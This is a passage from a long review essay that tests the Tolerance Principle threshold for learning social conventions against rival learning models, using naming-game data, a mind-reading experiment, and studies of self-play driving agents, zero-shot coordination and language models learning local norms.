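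In general, as long as players choose the leading name at least as often as its share of memory, guessing by sampling from memory can't be right more often than always guessing the leading name. Players in the experiments met this condition at least when the leading name filled 48% of memory, since they chose it 61% of the time. If the researchers had counted exact matches and used the same memory for both rules, best reply should have matched or beaten the threshold rule. The reported order therefore depends on some further detail. The researchers may have counted a choice as correct if it was any of the names the rule allowed, as Centola and Baronchelli did to get 95% for the minimal naming game, or they may have assumed a different memory for best reply. Until that is clear, the 12.7 points are weak evidence that players sample.

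A fairer method compares the probability each rule gives to the name the player actually chose. If Ben says "Anna", the threshold rule gives that choice a probability of one third and best reply gives it zero. This method therefore favors a rule that correctly predicts how often people vary.

The evidence from the leading name's 48% share is better because it doesn't depend on how guesses are scored. Under best reply, players would always choose the leading name, but they chose it only 61% of the time, too rarely for occasional slips to explain. But 61% is also well above the 48% that sampling predicts. If 48% is an average over many players, some of them may have been past the threshold, and their commitment would raise the 61% figure. Otherwise, people below the threshold favour the leading name more than the rule allows.

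A smooth rule would produce the same number. If players squared each name's share before sampling, they would exaggerate a lead without any threshold. With one name at 48% and two others at 26% each, they would choose the leading name 63% of the time. The two rules differ most around the eighth slot. If a single rival fills the rest of the memory, moving from seven slots to eight raises the leading name's chance of being chosen from 58% to 100% under the threshold rule, and from 66% to 80% under the squared rule. A table of how often people chose the leading name for each number of slots it filled would show whether the rate jumps at eight.

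Best reply's 31% accuracy in the early rounds is weaker evidence against it than it seems. In the second round, a player has met only one name. Best reply and sampling both predict that she will switch to it, so both are wrong if she keeps typing her own first idea. The threshold rule makes the same mistake, because nobody can have committed to a name yet. 31% is also much better than chance when a group of 24 produces dozens of names. The low score does show that people don't simply adopt the most common name they have met from the start, but it doesn't show what they do instead.

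### Other memory windows

The abstract calls the Tolerance Principle "parameter-free", but *N* here is the memory window, which researchers have to estimate. *How People Learn Social Norms* reports that the threshold rule outperformed the alternatives across a range of assumptions about memory.

This check matters because the cut-off moves with the window:

| Memory window | *N*/ln *N* | Slots a name must fill | Share of memory |
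|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.35 | 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 4.10 | 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 4.34 | 6 | 60% |
| 11 | 4.59 | 7 | 64% |
| 12 | 4.83 | 8 | 67% |
| 13 | 5.07 | 8 | 62% |
| 24 | 7.55 | 17 | 71% |
| 100 | 21.71 | 79 | 79% |

For windows of 9 to 13, which Centola and colleagues found to fit their players, the required share varies between 56% and 67%. If the threshold rule does well throughout this range, that supports a threshold above one half. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, since a learner who always required 60% or two thirds would do about as well. With a window of 12, the Tolerance Principle and "at least two thirds" are the same rule.

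Another difficulty is that two names can pass at once when the memory window is very short. With six encounters, a name needs only three, so both names pass if the memory holds three Marys and three Annas. With seven or more, a name always needs a majority, so only one can pass at a time.

In all these models, a player remembers the most recent encounters perfectly and nothing before them. Real memories presumably fade. Centola and colleagues considered gradual decay but chose a fixed window because decay would have required more parameters. The choice makes little difference in principle for best reply, since a player can give older encounters less weight and still pick the leading name. But the Tolerance Principle needs a whole number of items, which a fading memory doesn't supply.

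### Bayesian learners

Guilbeault and colleagues report that the threshold rule also did better than a variety of other optimizing rules, including Bayesian inference. This comparison matters because best reply is a crude form of optimizing, and people might use a cleverer one.

How much this rules out depends on the kind of Bayesian learner. The simplest kinds behave much like best repliers or samplers, so including them adds little to the test. A more serious rival to the threshold rule is a Bayesian who believes that the group has a single convention and waits until she is fairly sure what it is. Like someone following the threshold rule, she would vary her choices at first and then commit to one.

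Two memories show how the Bayesian differs from a threshold follower. The first has eight Marys and four Annas. The second has seven Marys and five other names that occur once each. A threshold follower commits to Mary in the first case but not in the second, which has one exception too many. Suppose the Bayesian considers all six names equally likely at the start, and expects partners to use the convention 60% of the time and each other name 8% of the time. Her confidence depends on how far Mary is ahead of each rival. The odds that Mary is the convention are about 3,000 to 1 in the first memory and about 36,000 to 1 in the second, so she is surer of Mary in the memory where a threshold follower is still sampling.

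The Tolerance Principle treats all exceptions alike, whether or not they agree with each other. This makes sense for verbs, because a child has to memorize each irregular verb anyway. It makes less sense for conventions. If someone remembers four people who all said Anna, those people might be starting a rival convention, but if the four each said something different, they were probably confused. Comparing the choices people make with these two kinds of memory would directly test whether people also treat all exceptions alike.

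### Overturning a convention

The threshold rule also has to explain why committed minorities of up to 21% failed in the 2018 experiments and those of 25% or more succeeded. Guilbeault and colleagues simulated groups of agents that followed either the threshold rule or imitation and then met a committed minority. According to *How People Learn Social Norms*, threshold followers had a tipping point within the range seen in the experiments, for several group sizes. Imitators gave up their convention when as few as 10% of the group dissented, much as agents in the minimal naming game do.

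A calculation illustrates why a small minority gets nowhere. Somebody who follows the old convention keeps to it as long as at most four of the last twelve names were different. If partners choose independently and only the committed players dissent, the chance of meeting five or more dissenting names is:

- about 0.4% if dissenters make up 10% of partners
- about 7% at 20%
- about 16% at 25%

The chance of meeting five dissenting names out of twelve grows much faster than the minority does. A player who meets that many starts sampling rather than switching at once, and says the new name 42% of the time. Other players then remember more dissenting names, so some of them start sampling too.

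The equation for best repliers, *q* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*(*q*), also gives the minority size at which the new name takes over under the threshold rule. Here *c* is the committed share of the group, *q* is the share of new names among those that players hear, and *f*(*q*) is the probability that an ordinary player says the new name. Only *f*(*q*) differs for the threshold rule, where it is the chance of at least eight new names in memory, plus the chances of five, six and seven, each multiplied by the probability of then drawing the new name. With a window of 12, the old convention can survive indefinitely in a large group only if the minority is below about 19.5%, compared with 24.2% for best repliers.

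The failure of a 21% minority in the experiments can still fit the threshold rule, because a minority just above the tipping point needs a long time to succeed. In the same idealized large group, a minority of 21% would have brought only about 12% of ordinary players' choices over to the new name after 45 rounds, the average length of the trials, and an experimenter would record that as a failure. A minority of 25% would have brought over around 70% of those choices in the same time.

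Best repliers would switch much more slowly than people who follow the threshold rule. Faced with a minority of 25%, they would all convert eventually, but after 45 rounds they would be using the new name less than 10% of the time. In the experiments, minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the others. The speed of the change therefore favours the threshold rule, although both rules put the tipping point in roughly the same region, and best reply's 24.2% is if anything closer to the boundary between the failed and the successful groups.

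These figures are for very large groups, and chance can speed up or delay a change considerably among 24 people. Centola and colleagues found that best reply fitted their results well in simulations of groups of 24, but they ran those simulations for 100 rounds, which is long enough that a slow rule and a fast one can reach the same final result. Comparing how many players had switched after each round would distinguish the rules better than comparing the final results.

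The result also depends on when players stop always using the old name. If they kept to it until the new name filled eight of their last twelve slots, instead of sampling as soon as the old name fell below eight, a minority of 25% would have far more trouble spreading the new name. At the start, only about 0.3% of players would have at least eight new names among their last twelve, compared with the 16% who have at least five.

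### The mind-reading game

All the evidence so far comes from the researchers' analysis of games about names, using data that others had collected years earlier. People might treat naming as a language task and learn names the way they learn grammar. It is also hard to control what evidence each player gets when everyone in the group is learning. The researchers therefore ran a new experiment and preregistered it, recording their plan before they collected the data.

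In this mind-reading game, as Levitt describes it, a player had to predict whether another person would choose red or blue. The other person's choices followed a pattern, but the player saw noisy signals of them, some of which contradicted the rest. The researchers controlled the amount of noise. OKDiario reports that they recruited 800 people, of whom 782 finished the task and passed an attention check.

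The game resembles Ana's problem if the town already has a habit. She has to discover that habit from imperfect evidence, and her own behaviour doesn't change it. Unlike in the naming game, a player with enough signals can be right or wrong, and the experimenter knows which.

How the rules differ here is easiest to see with an example. Suppose that a player sees 12 signals and that noise flips each of them independently with a fixed probability. The table shows how often players would then predict the colour that the other person really prefers, and how many threshold followers would have settled on either colour:

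| Signals flipped by noise | Sampling | Threshold rule | Best reply | Threshold followers who have settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 80% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| 30% | 70% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
| 40% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 50% |

With little noise, the threshold rule and best reply can't be told apart, and even at 40% noise they differ by only about five percentage points in how often they are right. They differ far more in whether players settle on a choice. At 40% noise, half of the players following the threshold rule would still be wavering, while every player using best reply would have a firm choice unless the signals were tied at six each. The best way to distinguish the two rules is therefore to check whether players keep changing their minds in noisy conditions.

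Guilbeault and colleagues report that the Tolerance Principle reproduced people's learning rates in this game better than any of the other models. This supports a threshold more strongly than the reanalysis of the naming games does, because the researchers committed to the test in advance, used a task that had nothing to do with words, and controlled what the players saw. The result is also less likely to depend on some peculiarity of how groups converge.

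It is less clear that the threshold lies exactly where Yang's formula puts it. Adults are known to match probabilities when they guess repeatedly between two colours, so one would expect some sampling here whatever makes them stop. And if players judge by about a dozen signals, any rule that requires roughly two thirds of those signals to agree will fit as well as *N*/ln *N* does. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to vary how many signals people get. After six signals, the Tolerance Principle lets a player settle when three agree, even though the other three support the other colour. After 100, it requires 79 to agree, whereas a two-thirds rule requires 67.

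## Other explanations of why people suddenly commit

In the naming games, players varied their choices at first and later kept to one name. The threshold rule describes this change, but so would many other rules in which people explore for a while and then settle. The data support the *N*/ln *N* threshold in particular only if those other rules fit less well.

The abstract of *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions* lists imitation and several kinds of optimizing, including Bayesian inference, as the rivals that Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang tested. *How People Learn Social Norms* adds sampling. Imitators, samplers and exact best repliers never change their way of choosing, however much evidence they have. Some of the other optimizing models may have allowed for such a change, depending on their details. Neither the abstract nor *How People Learn Social Norms* mentions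 a fixed cut-off, noise that falls with experience, separate beliefs about partners and communities, or virtual bargaining. Others could add these four to the same round-by-round comparison, because the researchers have released their analysis as *Code for "A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions"*. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the study.

### Best replies that become less noisy

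A strict best replier always chooses the leading name, and people clearly did not. But they might have been trying to, and often failing because they misremembered or wanted to give another name a chance. The logit version of best reply makes the probability of choosing a name proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is the name's share of memory and β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. If β grows with experience, the player will move from exploring to settling without any threshold.

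If Ben remembers six Marys, four Annas and two Sues, he says Mary 45% of the time when β is 2, 62% when it is 5 and 82% when it is 10. Under the threshold rule, he says Mary half the time, however long he has been playing. Researchers could therefore compare players with the same memory at different stages of a game.

The 2018 experiments are useful for comparing these two rules because the committed minorities arrived after the group had agreed on a name. Suppose an experienced player has seen the old name seven times in the last twelve rounds and the new one five times. A threshold follower would go back to sampling and say the old name 58% of the time. A noisy best replier whose β has risen to 10 would still say it 84% of the time.

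Constant noise might even be enough to explain the sudden commitment. When a leading name filled 48% of players' memory, they chose it 61% of the time. A β of about 5.2 gives the same figure if two other names shared the rest equally. With that β and a single rival, a player says the leading name 70% of the time when it fills seven of twelve memory slots, 85% at eight and 97% at ten. In the mixed groups of 24, the winning name went from 60% of players to all of them in about ten rounds, so a typical memory passed quickly through the middle of this range. Players could therefore seem to change how they choose when only the names in their memory had changed.

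### A fixed share or a fixed lead

If people do have a cut-off, it need not follow Yang's formula. Someone who remembers twelve encounters, and commits to a convention once a fixed share of them support it, will commit at eight if that share is above 58.3% and no higher than 66.7%. The Tolerance Principle also predicts eight.

A Bayesian can settle at eight too. Suppose there are two options and she expects each partner to follow the convention two thirds of the time. Each encounter then doubles the odds in favour of the option her partner uses. To be at least 90% sure, she needs odds of at least 9 to 1. After an even number of encounters, a lead of two gives only 4 to 1, while a lead of four gives 16 to 1, so she settles when one option is four ahead.

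The three rules give very different answers for other numbers of encounters:

| Encounters | Tolerance Principle | At least two thirds | Bayesian who wants to be 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 50 | 38 | 34 | 27 |
| 100 | 79 | 67 | 52 |

As the number of encounters grows, the Tolerance Principle requires a larger share and the fixed cut-off requires the same share. The Bayesian requires a smaller share, because a lead of four is equally convincing in a long record and a short one. The rules agree at only one of the five numbers in the table, twelve, which is the memory window the researchers used for the naming games.

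Experimenters can't lengthen people's memories on request, but they could show players a list of names, each typed by a different person, and pay them for matching the next person. Two lists would separate the Tolerance Principle from the two-thirds rule:

- **Six names, with three Marys and three names that occur once each.** The Tolerance Principle predicts that players always say Mary. Under a two-thirds rule they are still sampling, and say it half the time.
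- **Fifty names, of which 36 are Mary.** Under the Tolerance Principle players are still sampling, and say Mary 72% of the time. Under a two-thirds rule they always say it.

A player who says Mary 72% of the time would say it twenty times in a row only about once in 700 attempts, so this test would not need a large sample. Its weakness is that people may not take in all fifty names. If they look at only a dozen, the experimenter no longer knows *N*.

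In principle, lists of 12 and 24 names would be enough to distinguish the Tolerance Principle from any fixed cut-off. The principle predicts that a player settles on a name once it occurs 8 times out of 12, or 17 times out of 24. No fixed share gives both thresholds, because the first requires a cut-off of at most two thirds and the second a higher one. But the two-thirds rule and the Tolerance Principle differ only when a name occurs exactly 16 times out of 24, and a few careless answers could hide that difference.

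People may also have different cut-offs. Suppose that players are equally likely to settle on the leading name at six, seven, eight, nine or ten slots out of twelve, and that they sample below that cut-off. With one rival name, they will on average say the leading name 75% of the time when it fills seven slots, 87% at eight and 95% at nine. For a group of identical noisy best repliers with a β of 5.2, the figures would be 70%, 85% and 93%. The averages are similar, although only the players in the first group have sharp thresholds.

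Research on how products and behaviours spread offers a way to measure each person's threshold. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025), participants in groups of five stated in advance whether they would adopt a product if none, one, two, three or all four of the others did. The experimenters then counted how many of the others had chosen to adopt and paid each participant according to her answer for that number. She could not influence the count, so she had no reason to misreport. Players in a naming game could likewise say what they would type after seeing Mary five times out of twelve, six times, and so on. They would have to answer each question several times, because people below the threshold are expected to vary their choices. Being asked directly might also make them more consistent than they are in play.

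Finding a threshold would not rule out Bayesian reasoning. The simulated agents in *Threshold Learning Dynamics in Social Networks* (2011) receive signals about which action is better, and change their action only if a large enough fraction of their neighbours have already done so. Agents who apply Bayes' rule but remember only their current action can behave this way. The populations learned the better action only at intermediate thresholds; they froze if the threshold was too high and never stopped changing if it was too low. People might therefore use a moderate threshold, whatever its exact value, simply because moderate thresholds work.

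### Repeating what has worked

Win-stay/lose-shift resembles the imitation rule in the 2026 comparison, since both repeat a name that has just matched. They differ after a mismatch, when an imitator goes back to the last successful name and a lose-shift player drops the one she has just used. Strict lose-shift poorly describes people who already have a convention. With a committed minority of 20%, lose-shift players would abandon the convention after about every fifth round, but people in the groups where minorities failed mostly kept to it.

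Reinforcement can be gentler than that. Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2022), in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, describe a model in which each agent has an aspiration level, the payoff that separates success from failure in its eyes. The agent subtracts this level from the payoff it has just received and scales the result to lie between −1 and 1, which gives a stimulus *s*. If *p* is the probability of the action it has just taken and *l* is its learning rate, the new probability is

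- *p* + (1 − *p*)*ls* if *s* is zero or more,
- *p* + *pls* if *s* is below zero.

In their game, a match paid 1 and a mismatch cost 0.5. With an aspiration level of 0.25, every match gives a stimulus of 1 and every mismatch gives −1. If *l* is 1, the agent follows win-stay/lose-shift exactly. If *l* is 0.3 and the agent starts with a 50% probability of choosing an option, three matches in a row with that option raise the probability to 83%, and five raise it to 92%. One mismatch then lowers it to 64%. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, but the agent judges whether a payoff is good enough, whereas a threshold follower judges whether the evidence is good enough.

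An aspiration level below −0.5 would make even a mismatch count as a success, so the agent would settle on whatever it happened to try.

The two accounts differ most clearly for players who have seen the same names but been rewarded differently. Suppose Ben and another player have each seen partners type "Mary" in eight of twelve rounds. Ben often typed "Mary" too and was paid for it, while the other player never typed it. Under the threshold rule, both now say Mary. But if the second player learns only from her own rewards, and many names are in circulation, she has not learned to prefer Mary to the others.

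Ozaita and colleagues found that a simple version of their model reproduced how often people coordinated in their experiment. However, they tuned the learning rate to those results and did not compare the model with a threshold rule, so the fit shows only that gradual reinforcement is a serious candidate explanation.

### Learning about a partner and about a community

Players in the naming games did not know who their partners were, but in daily life people usually do. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) presents a Bayesian model of how people learn one partner's habits and a whole community's conventions at the same time. The model is called CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference).

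A CHAI learner has beliefs at two levels. Θ stands for how people in the community generally use words, and φₖ for how a particular partner, *k*, uses them. After observing that partner's behaviour, *D*ₖ, the learner revises both:

*P*(φₖ, Θ | *D*ₖ) ∝ *P*(*D*ₖ | φₖ) × *P*(φₖ | Θ) × *P*(Θ).

The first factor on the right measures how well a supposed usage explains what the partner did. The second is how common that usage would be in a community of a given kind, and the third is how plausible that kind of community seemed beforehand. With a stranger, the learner relies on what she believes about the community, but as she gets to know him, she relies more on his own behaviour. If several partners are alike, she expects the next stranger to resemble them.

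A simple example shows how this differs from counting encounters. Suppose each person always calls a face by the same name, either Mary or Anna, and Ben at first considers every possible split of the community equally likely. If he hears "Mary" from eight different people, he should expect the next stranger to say it with probability 9/10. If he hears it eight times from one person, he should be certain that she will say it again, but expect it from the next stranger with probability only 2/3. The threshold rule, as the 2026 study applies it, treats the eight Marys the same in both cases.

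Experiments in which people describe odd shapes to each other show that they do keep track of partners. A speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and need only "martini" after three to six repetitions. In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds, and speakers went back to long descriptions. Fay and colleagues reported in 2010 that this reset fades as people change partners repeatedly. People in communities of eight drew concepts for one partner after another, and they started afresh with the first few, but their first drawings for later partners increasingly resembled those they had already settled on. The study had only four such communities.

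*Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020) tested an earlier version of the hierarchical model on people who played a communication game with a series of partners in a small community. The players adapted to individual partners while the community converged, and the researchers report that this combination distinguished their model from the alternatives. A rule with one memory for all partners cannot produce the reset.

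CHAI agents can also commit suddenly. Hawkins and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of agents that had two words for two objects. If the listener's first guess was right, both agents immediately took the word to mean that object, and they quickly settled on a code. If the guess was wrong, the two drew conflicting conclusions, and their code depended on later choices. The agents learned so much from one success because they assumed that each word names exactly one object. They also discounted old evidence, giving each trial 80% of the weight of the one after it, so a trial three rounds back counted about half as much as the latest.

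The naming-game records can't be used to test CHAI's main idea, because partners were anonymous. Rerunning the 2015 ring networks with visible identities would test it. Each player in those networks met the same four people repeatedly, and a CHAI learner who could identify them would use different names with different neighbours if doing so succeeded.

### Choosing what the players would have agreed on

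The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed in 2014 that people often coordinate by virtual bargaining. Each player works out what they would agree on if they could talk, and then does her part. In the stag hunt, they would agree on stag, which gives both hunters more. Virtual bargainers therefore hunt stag even if everyone they know has hunted hare, whereas players who choose the best reply to that history hunt hare.

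Virtual bargaining explains less when the options are equally good. Ana and Ben would agree to do the same thing, but neither would care which. Even if they agreed to follow local custom, each would still have to learn it from a different handful of neighbours. Virtual bargaining could explain why someone treats an apparent custom as binding, but not how much evidence she needs before she decides it is a custom.

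An experimenter could test virtual bargaining by changing the payoffs. Suppose a group has settled on Mary, and everyone then hears that a match on Anna will pay four times as much. Virtual bargainers should switch to Anna in the next round. Threshold followers would keep saying Mary because they have twelve instances of it in memory, and best repliers would keep saying it because they expect nobody to say Anna. The naming games did not include such a change, since every name paid the same.

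### From equal names to unequal lives

Levitt (2026) reports in *The secret to human ‘brilliance’ that AI just can’t match*, a reprint of her Stanford article, that the researchers considered other settings, including social media, but chose games because they could control them better. Guilbeault argues that anyone who cannot explain behaviour in a simple game has little chance of explaining it in more complicated settings. That is a good reason to start with games, but a rule that works in games may still fail elsewhere.

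Payoffs are the clearest difference. The Tolerance Principle has no term for the size of the loss from a mistake. In Lewis's example, the first option either gains a player 3 or loses her 26, while the second earns her 1 or nothing. If eight of her last twelve partners chose the first option, a player following the threshold would commit to it. If later partners chose it at the same rate, she would lose 6.7 per round on average, when the second option would have earned her 0.33. People presumably demand more evidence when a mistake could lose them more, but the principle's threshold depends only on *N*.

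Unequal payoffs also allow conventions that involve more than one option, such as the turn-taking that Hawkins and Goldstone observed. In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) simulated robots that matched the efficiency and fairness of the pairs in that study. Built-in reflexes steered the robots towards rewards and away from collisions, and reinforcement learning shaped their strategy from round to round. The robots relied more on the learned strategy when more was at stake. They never counted a partner's past choices, so they used nothing like the Tolerance Principle.

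Identity may matter too. Ozaita and colleagues gave players in groups of 10 or 20 a blue or yellow virtual hat and let them see their partner's hat before choosing between two options. In some sessions, three quarters of a player's partners wore the player's own colour. Practically every group settled on a single option for everybody, although earlier models had suggested that people might come to use one option with blue hats and the other with yellow.

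The threshold rule makes no clear prediction in such cases, because the result depends on which encounters a player counts together. If a player has met six people in blue hats who all chose one option and six in yellow hats who all chose the other, neither option passes the threshold across all twelve encounters. If the player counts each colour separately, neither group has exceptions, and the player can adopt one rule for each. Yang divides German plurals in the same way. Ozaita's players seldom needed to separate the colours, but their hats had been assigned only minutes earlier and carried none of the loyalty or history of a dialect or religion.

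Neuroscience News' *Mathematical Rule for How Social Norms Click* says the threshold explains why bad workplace cultures are so hard to change. It also reports that Guilbeault and colleagues leave identity, status and power to future work, but these are much of the reason bad workplaces stay as they are. A junior employee may have seen plenty of evidence for a better custom and still follow the manager's. Hawkins and colleagues likewise note that the weaker side in an unequal relationship may have to adapt more, but they leave this out of their model.

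Even among equals, people may keep a convention that they would all like to replace. In the large laboratory study *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler found that groups often held on to harmful norms because members wanted to avoid the costs of the transition. These members have already learned what others do and know that another norm would be better, but they lack a reason to go first.

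## Trained agents and small networks, from 2018

The factory robots that Shoham and Tennenholtz imagined only had to agree with each other, so any convention they reached would work. A robot that joins people has to learn their existing conventions, because people are unlikely to change them to suit a machine. Since 2018, researchers have trained neural networks for this harder task. In 2026, Friedman, Harnad and Shi also tested whether a small network adopts a rule at the threshold the Tolerance Principle predicts.

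### Self-play and the side of the road

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning. A neural network, the agent's policy, takes in what the agent can observe and gives a probability for each possible action. An algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. In self-play, the other players are copies of the agent, so they improve as it does and nobody has to supply real partners.

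Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human Go players. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) explain why it works there and fails elsewhere in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, first released in 2018. When two players compete and one's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. In a coordination game such as driving, players need to find the same equilibrium. Cars that learned together to keep left do as well in training as cars that learned together to keep right, but a car from one group will crash in the other.

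Which convention emerges depends on chance. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that self-play gives agents no reason to prefer one side of the road. They add that agents used to driving among copies of themselves may drive much closer together than human reaction times allow.

Lerer and Peysakhovich showed this with ten agents moving around a small grid. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its goal, and lost 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. It could see only nearby agents and the direction of its goal. The researchers trained 20 separate groups for 800,000 games each. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent that moved to a group with the opposite convention did badly.

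### Adding a few observations

Their remedy was to show the agent a small sample of what members of the existing group do. Each observation consists of a situation *s* and the action *a* that somebody took in it. During self-play, the agent then learns to maximize

expected reward + λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over the sample, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the observed action, and λ is the weight of the sample (1 in their experiments). The logarithm is 0 if the agent is certain to do the same, −0.7 if it would do so half the time and −4.6 if it would do so 1% of the time. The agent therefore pays a penalty for disagreeing with the group. The sample doesn't have to teach it to drive, since it learns that from practice. It only has to tip the agent towards one side of the road while it could still go either way.

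They also proved a result about a simpler kind of learning, in which two players take turns switching to a best reply. Suppose that whenever one player's behaviour moves closer to a convention, the best reply to it does too. Then starting the players with some of the observed actions never prevents them from reaching the observed convention, and it can lead them there from starting points that would otherwise have led elsewhere. The players must remain free to change those actions later. For example, suppose five agents each earn 1 for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one of them must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, a state that five free agents would not stay in.

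In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each agent in the group, were enough for a newcomer to learn which side to drive on. A newcomer that only imitated those 20 actions, without self-play, did not learn to drive competently.

In the second game, which was about language, a speaker was given one of three landmarks as the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, which had to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18, or 6,840, codes with a different symbol for each landmark, and speakers and listeners from separate training runs could not communicate. A new speaker could learn the code by imitation alone, because it only had to match three landmarks to three symbols. A new listener also had to learn to move. It failed badly with imitation alone but did well with self-play and a fairly small sample to imitate.

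The third game was a stag hunt on a grid. A plant was worth 1 to whoever reached it, and a stag was worth 5 to each player if both reached it together and nothing otherwise. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting, because early in training the partner is too unskilled to hunt with. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs to train hunters that a new agent could join. New agents given a moderate sample of the hunters' moves often learned to hunt under the original payoffs. A sample can therefore lead an agent to a convention it would rarely learn through self-play alone.

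These successes depend on the group already having a stable convention, which players in the early rounds of a naming game lack. The partners were also artificial agents. The newcomer stopped learning once training ended, so it would keep to the group's old habits if the group changed them.

Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, compare the task to a French driver's in England, who needs only a few glimpses of the traffic to switch sides. They object that the earlier method needs a record of everything each English driver was reacting to. Their agents use some of these full records but also learn from records of actions alone. A second network learns to tell the agent's actions from the group's, and the agent learns to act in ways that the network misclassifies as the group's. In three tasks, their agents could do as well as others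 that had twice as many full records, and two full records could be enough to help. But the agents also needed thousands of records of actions alone, 4,096 in one task.

### Learning to drive like the locals

Driving researchers have since combined self-play with recordings from real roads. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then penalized their self-play agents for departing too far from the network's behavior. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used the same amount of human driving but far more practice, equivalent to about 63 years on the road. Agents trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of test scenes, compared with 0.7% for agents trained with the 30 minutes of data and 1.6% for an agent that learned mainly by imitating 52 days of driving. The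 other vehicles in these tests replayed recorded human journeys, so they could not react to the agent.

The human data also slowed the agents down. They took 64 time steps on average to reach their destinations with it, and 38 without it. Cornelisse and colleagues describe human drivers as satisficing, because they want to arrive on time rather than as soon as possible.

Some agents have switched sides of the road without seeing any local driving. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, took an agent that had learned to drive in Boston and let it practise by self-play on maps of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The share of journeys on which it reached its goal rose from 42% to over 90%. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, also report left-hand driving by agents that had no human demonstrations. Unlike the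 French driver, these agents did not have to infer the convention from other drivers, because Wang and colleagues' maps included the direction of traffic and Wu and colleagues' simulator penalized driving against the direction of a lane.

### Partners they have never met

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with independently trained partners without previous interaction. The usual approach is to train an agent with many different partners so that it doesn't depend on the habits of one. Researchers often test zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that inferred its partner's strategy during play outscored two other agents in a study with 119 people.

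Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They first trained several agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, and these agents developed different habits. For example, when holding an onion at a certain spot, some tended to walk left while others tended to go to the pot. The researchers then trained a new agent with all of them, including copies saved early in training, so that it also practised with unskilled partners. The new agent had to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which depends partly on what the partner does. It earned the highest scores of the six agents that 73 people played with, although it had never trained in the kitchens they used. Its training lasted 3 billion steps, equivalent to 15 million games of the length people played.

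This agent's connections do not change during a game. It adapts through a memory of the game so far, from which Zhang and colleagues could partly infer how skilled its partner was. They say this memory captures broad skill rather than a particular partner's intentions. Such an agent can work with many kinds of people without learning any group's convention. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also find that more varied training partners often aren't enough for reliable coordination with new ones.

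Cooks in Overcooked, like the players in Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment, can watch each other and get out of the way, but Ana and Ben each choose before seeing what the other does. If half of all towns greet and half stay silent, an agent will match no more than half the time on its first encounter in a new town, however much it has practiced with partners from different towns. To do better after that, it has to learn from the people it meets.

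### Working out a local norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning in simulated cafés, shops and other places. Each place had a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by, and everyone could see when somebody was punished for breaking it. A newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm, then had to complete new errands without breaking it.

Claude Opus 5, the best of the language models, succeeded 55.3% of the time. Agents that learned from scratch by reinforcement, with a million steps of practice for each norm, succeeded between 8% and 13% of the time. The human figure was 88%, but it counts only the best performance among the roughly four people who tried each norm, so a typical person may have done worse. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 44.0% of the time when it had to discover the norm and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm,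 so its difficulty was mostly in learning the norm.

The models learned mainly from their own violations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly assumed that it had to keep its distance from members of other social groups. It saw other agents break this supposed norm 173 times without punishment, but dropped the assumption only when its own move was punished. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own mistakes.

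Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found a different weakness. Their newcomers were also language models, and they joined a group whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a made-up norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Records of the last ten debates were not enough for newcomers to learn the norm. Newcomers with an extra component for inferring norms did better, but they also copied the quirks of individual members.

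The Tolerance Principle would separate a quirk from a norm. If one of two members has a quirk, it appears in about ten of the pair's last twenty messages, while the norm appears in all twenty. The principle allows only six exceptions in twenty, so a learner who followed it would adopt the norm and ignore the quirk. Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that children copy selectively, but they didn't give children this task.

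### BabyBERTa and the Tolerance Principle

Friedman and colleagues looked directly for a threshold. They used BabyBERTa, a network other researchers designed to learn from roughly as much language as a young child hears. But they started each copy with random connections and no knowledge of any language. During training, the software hides about 15% of the words or word pieces, and the network learns to predict them from the rest of the sentence.

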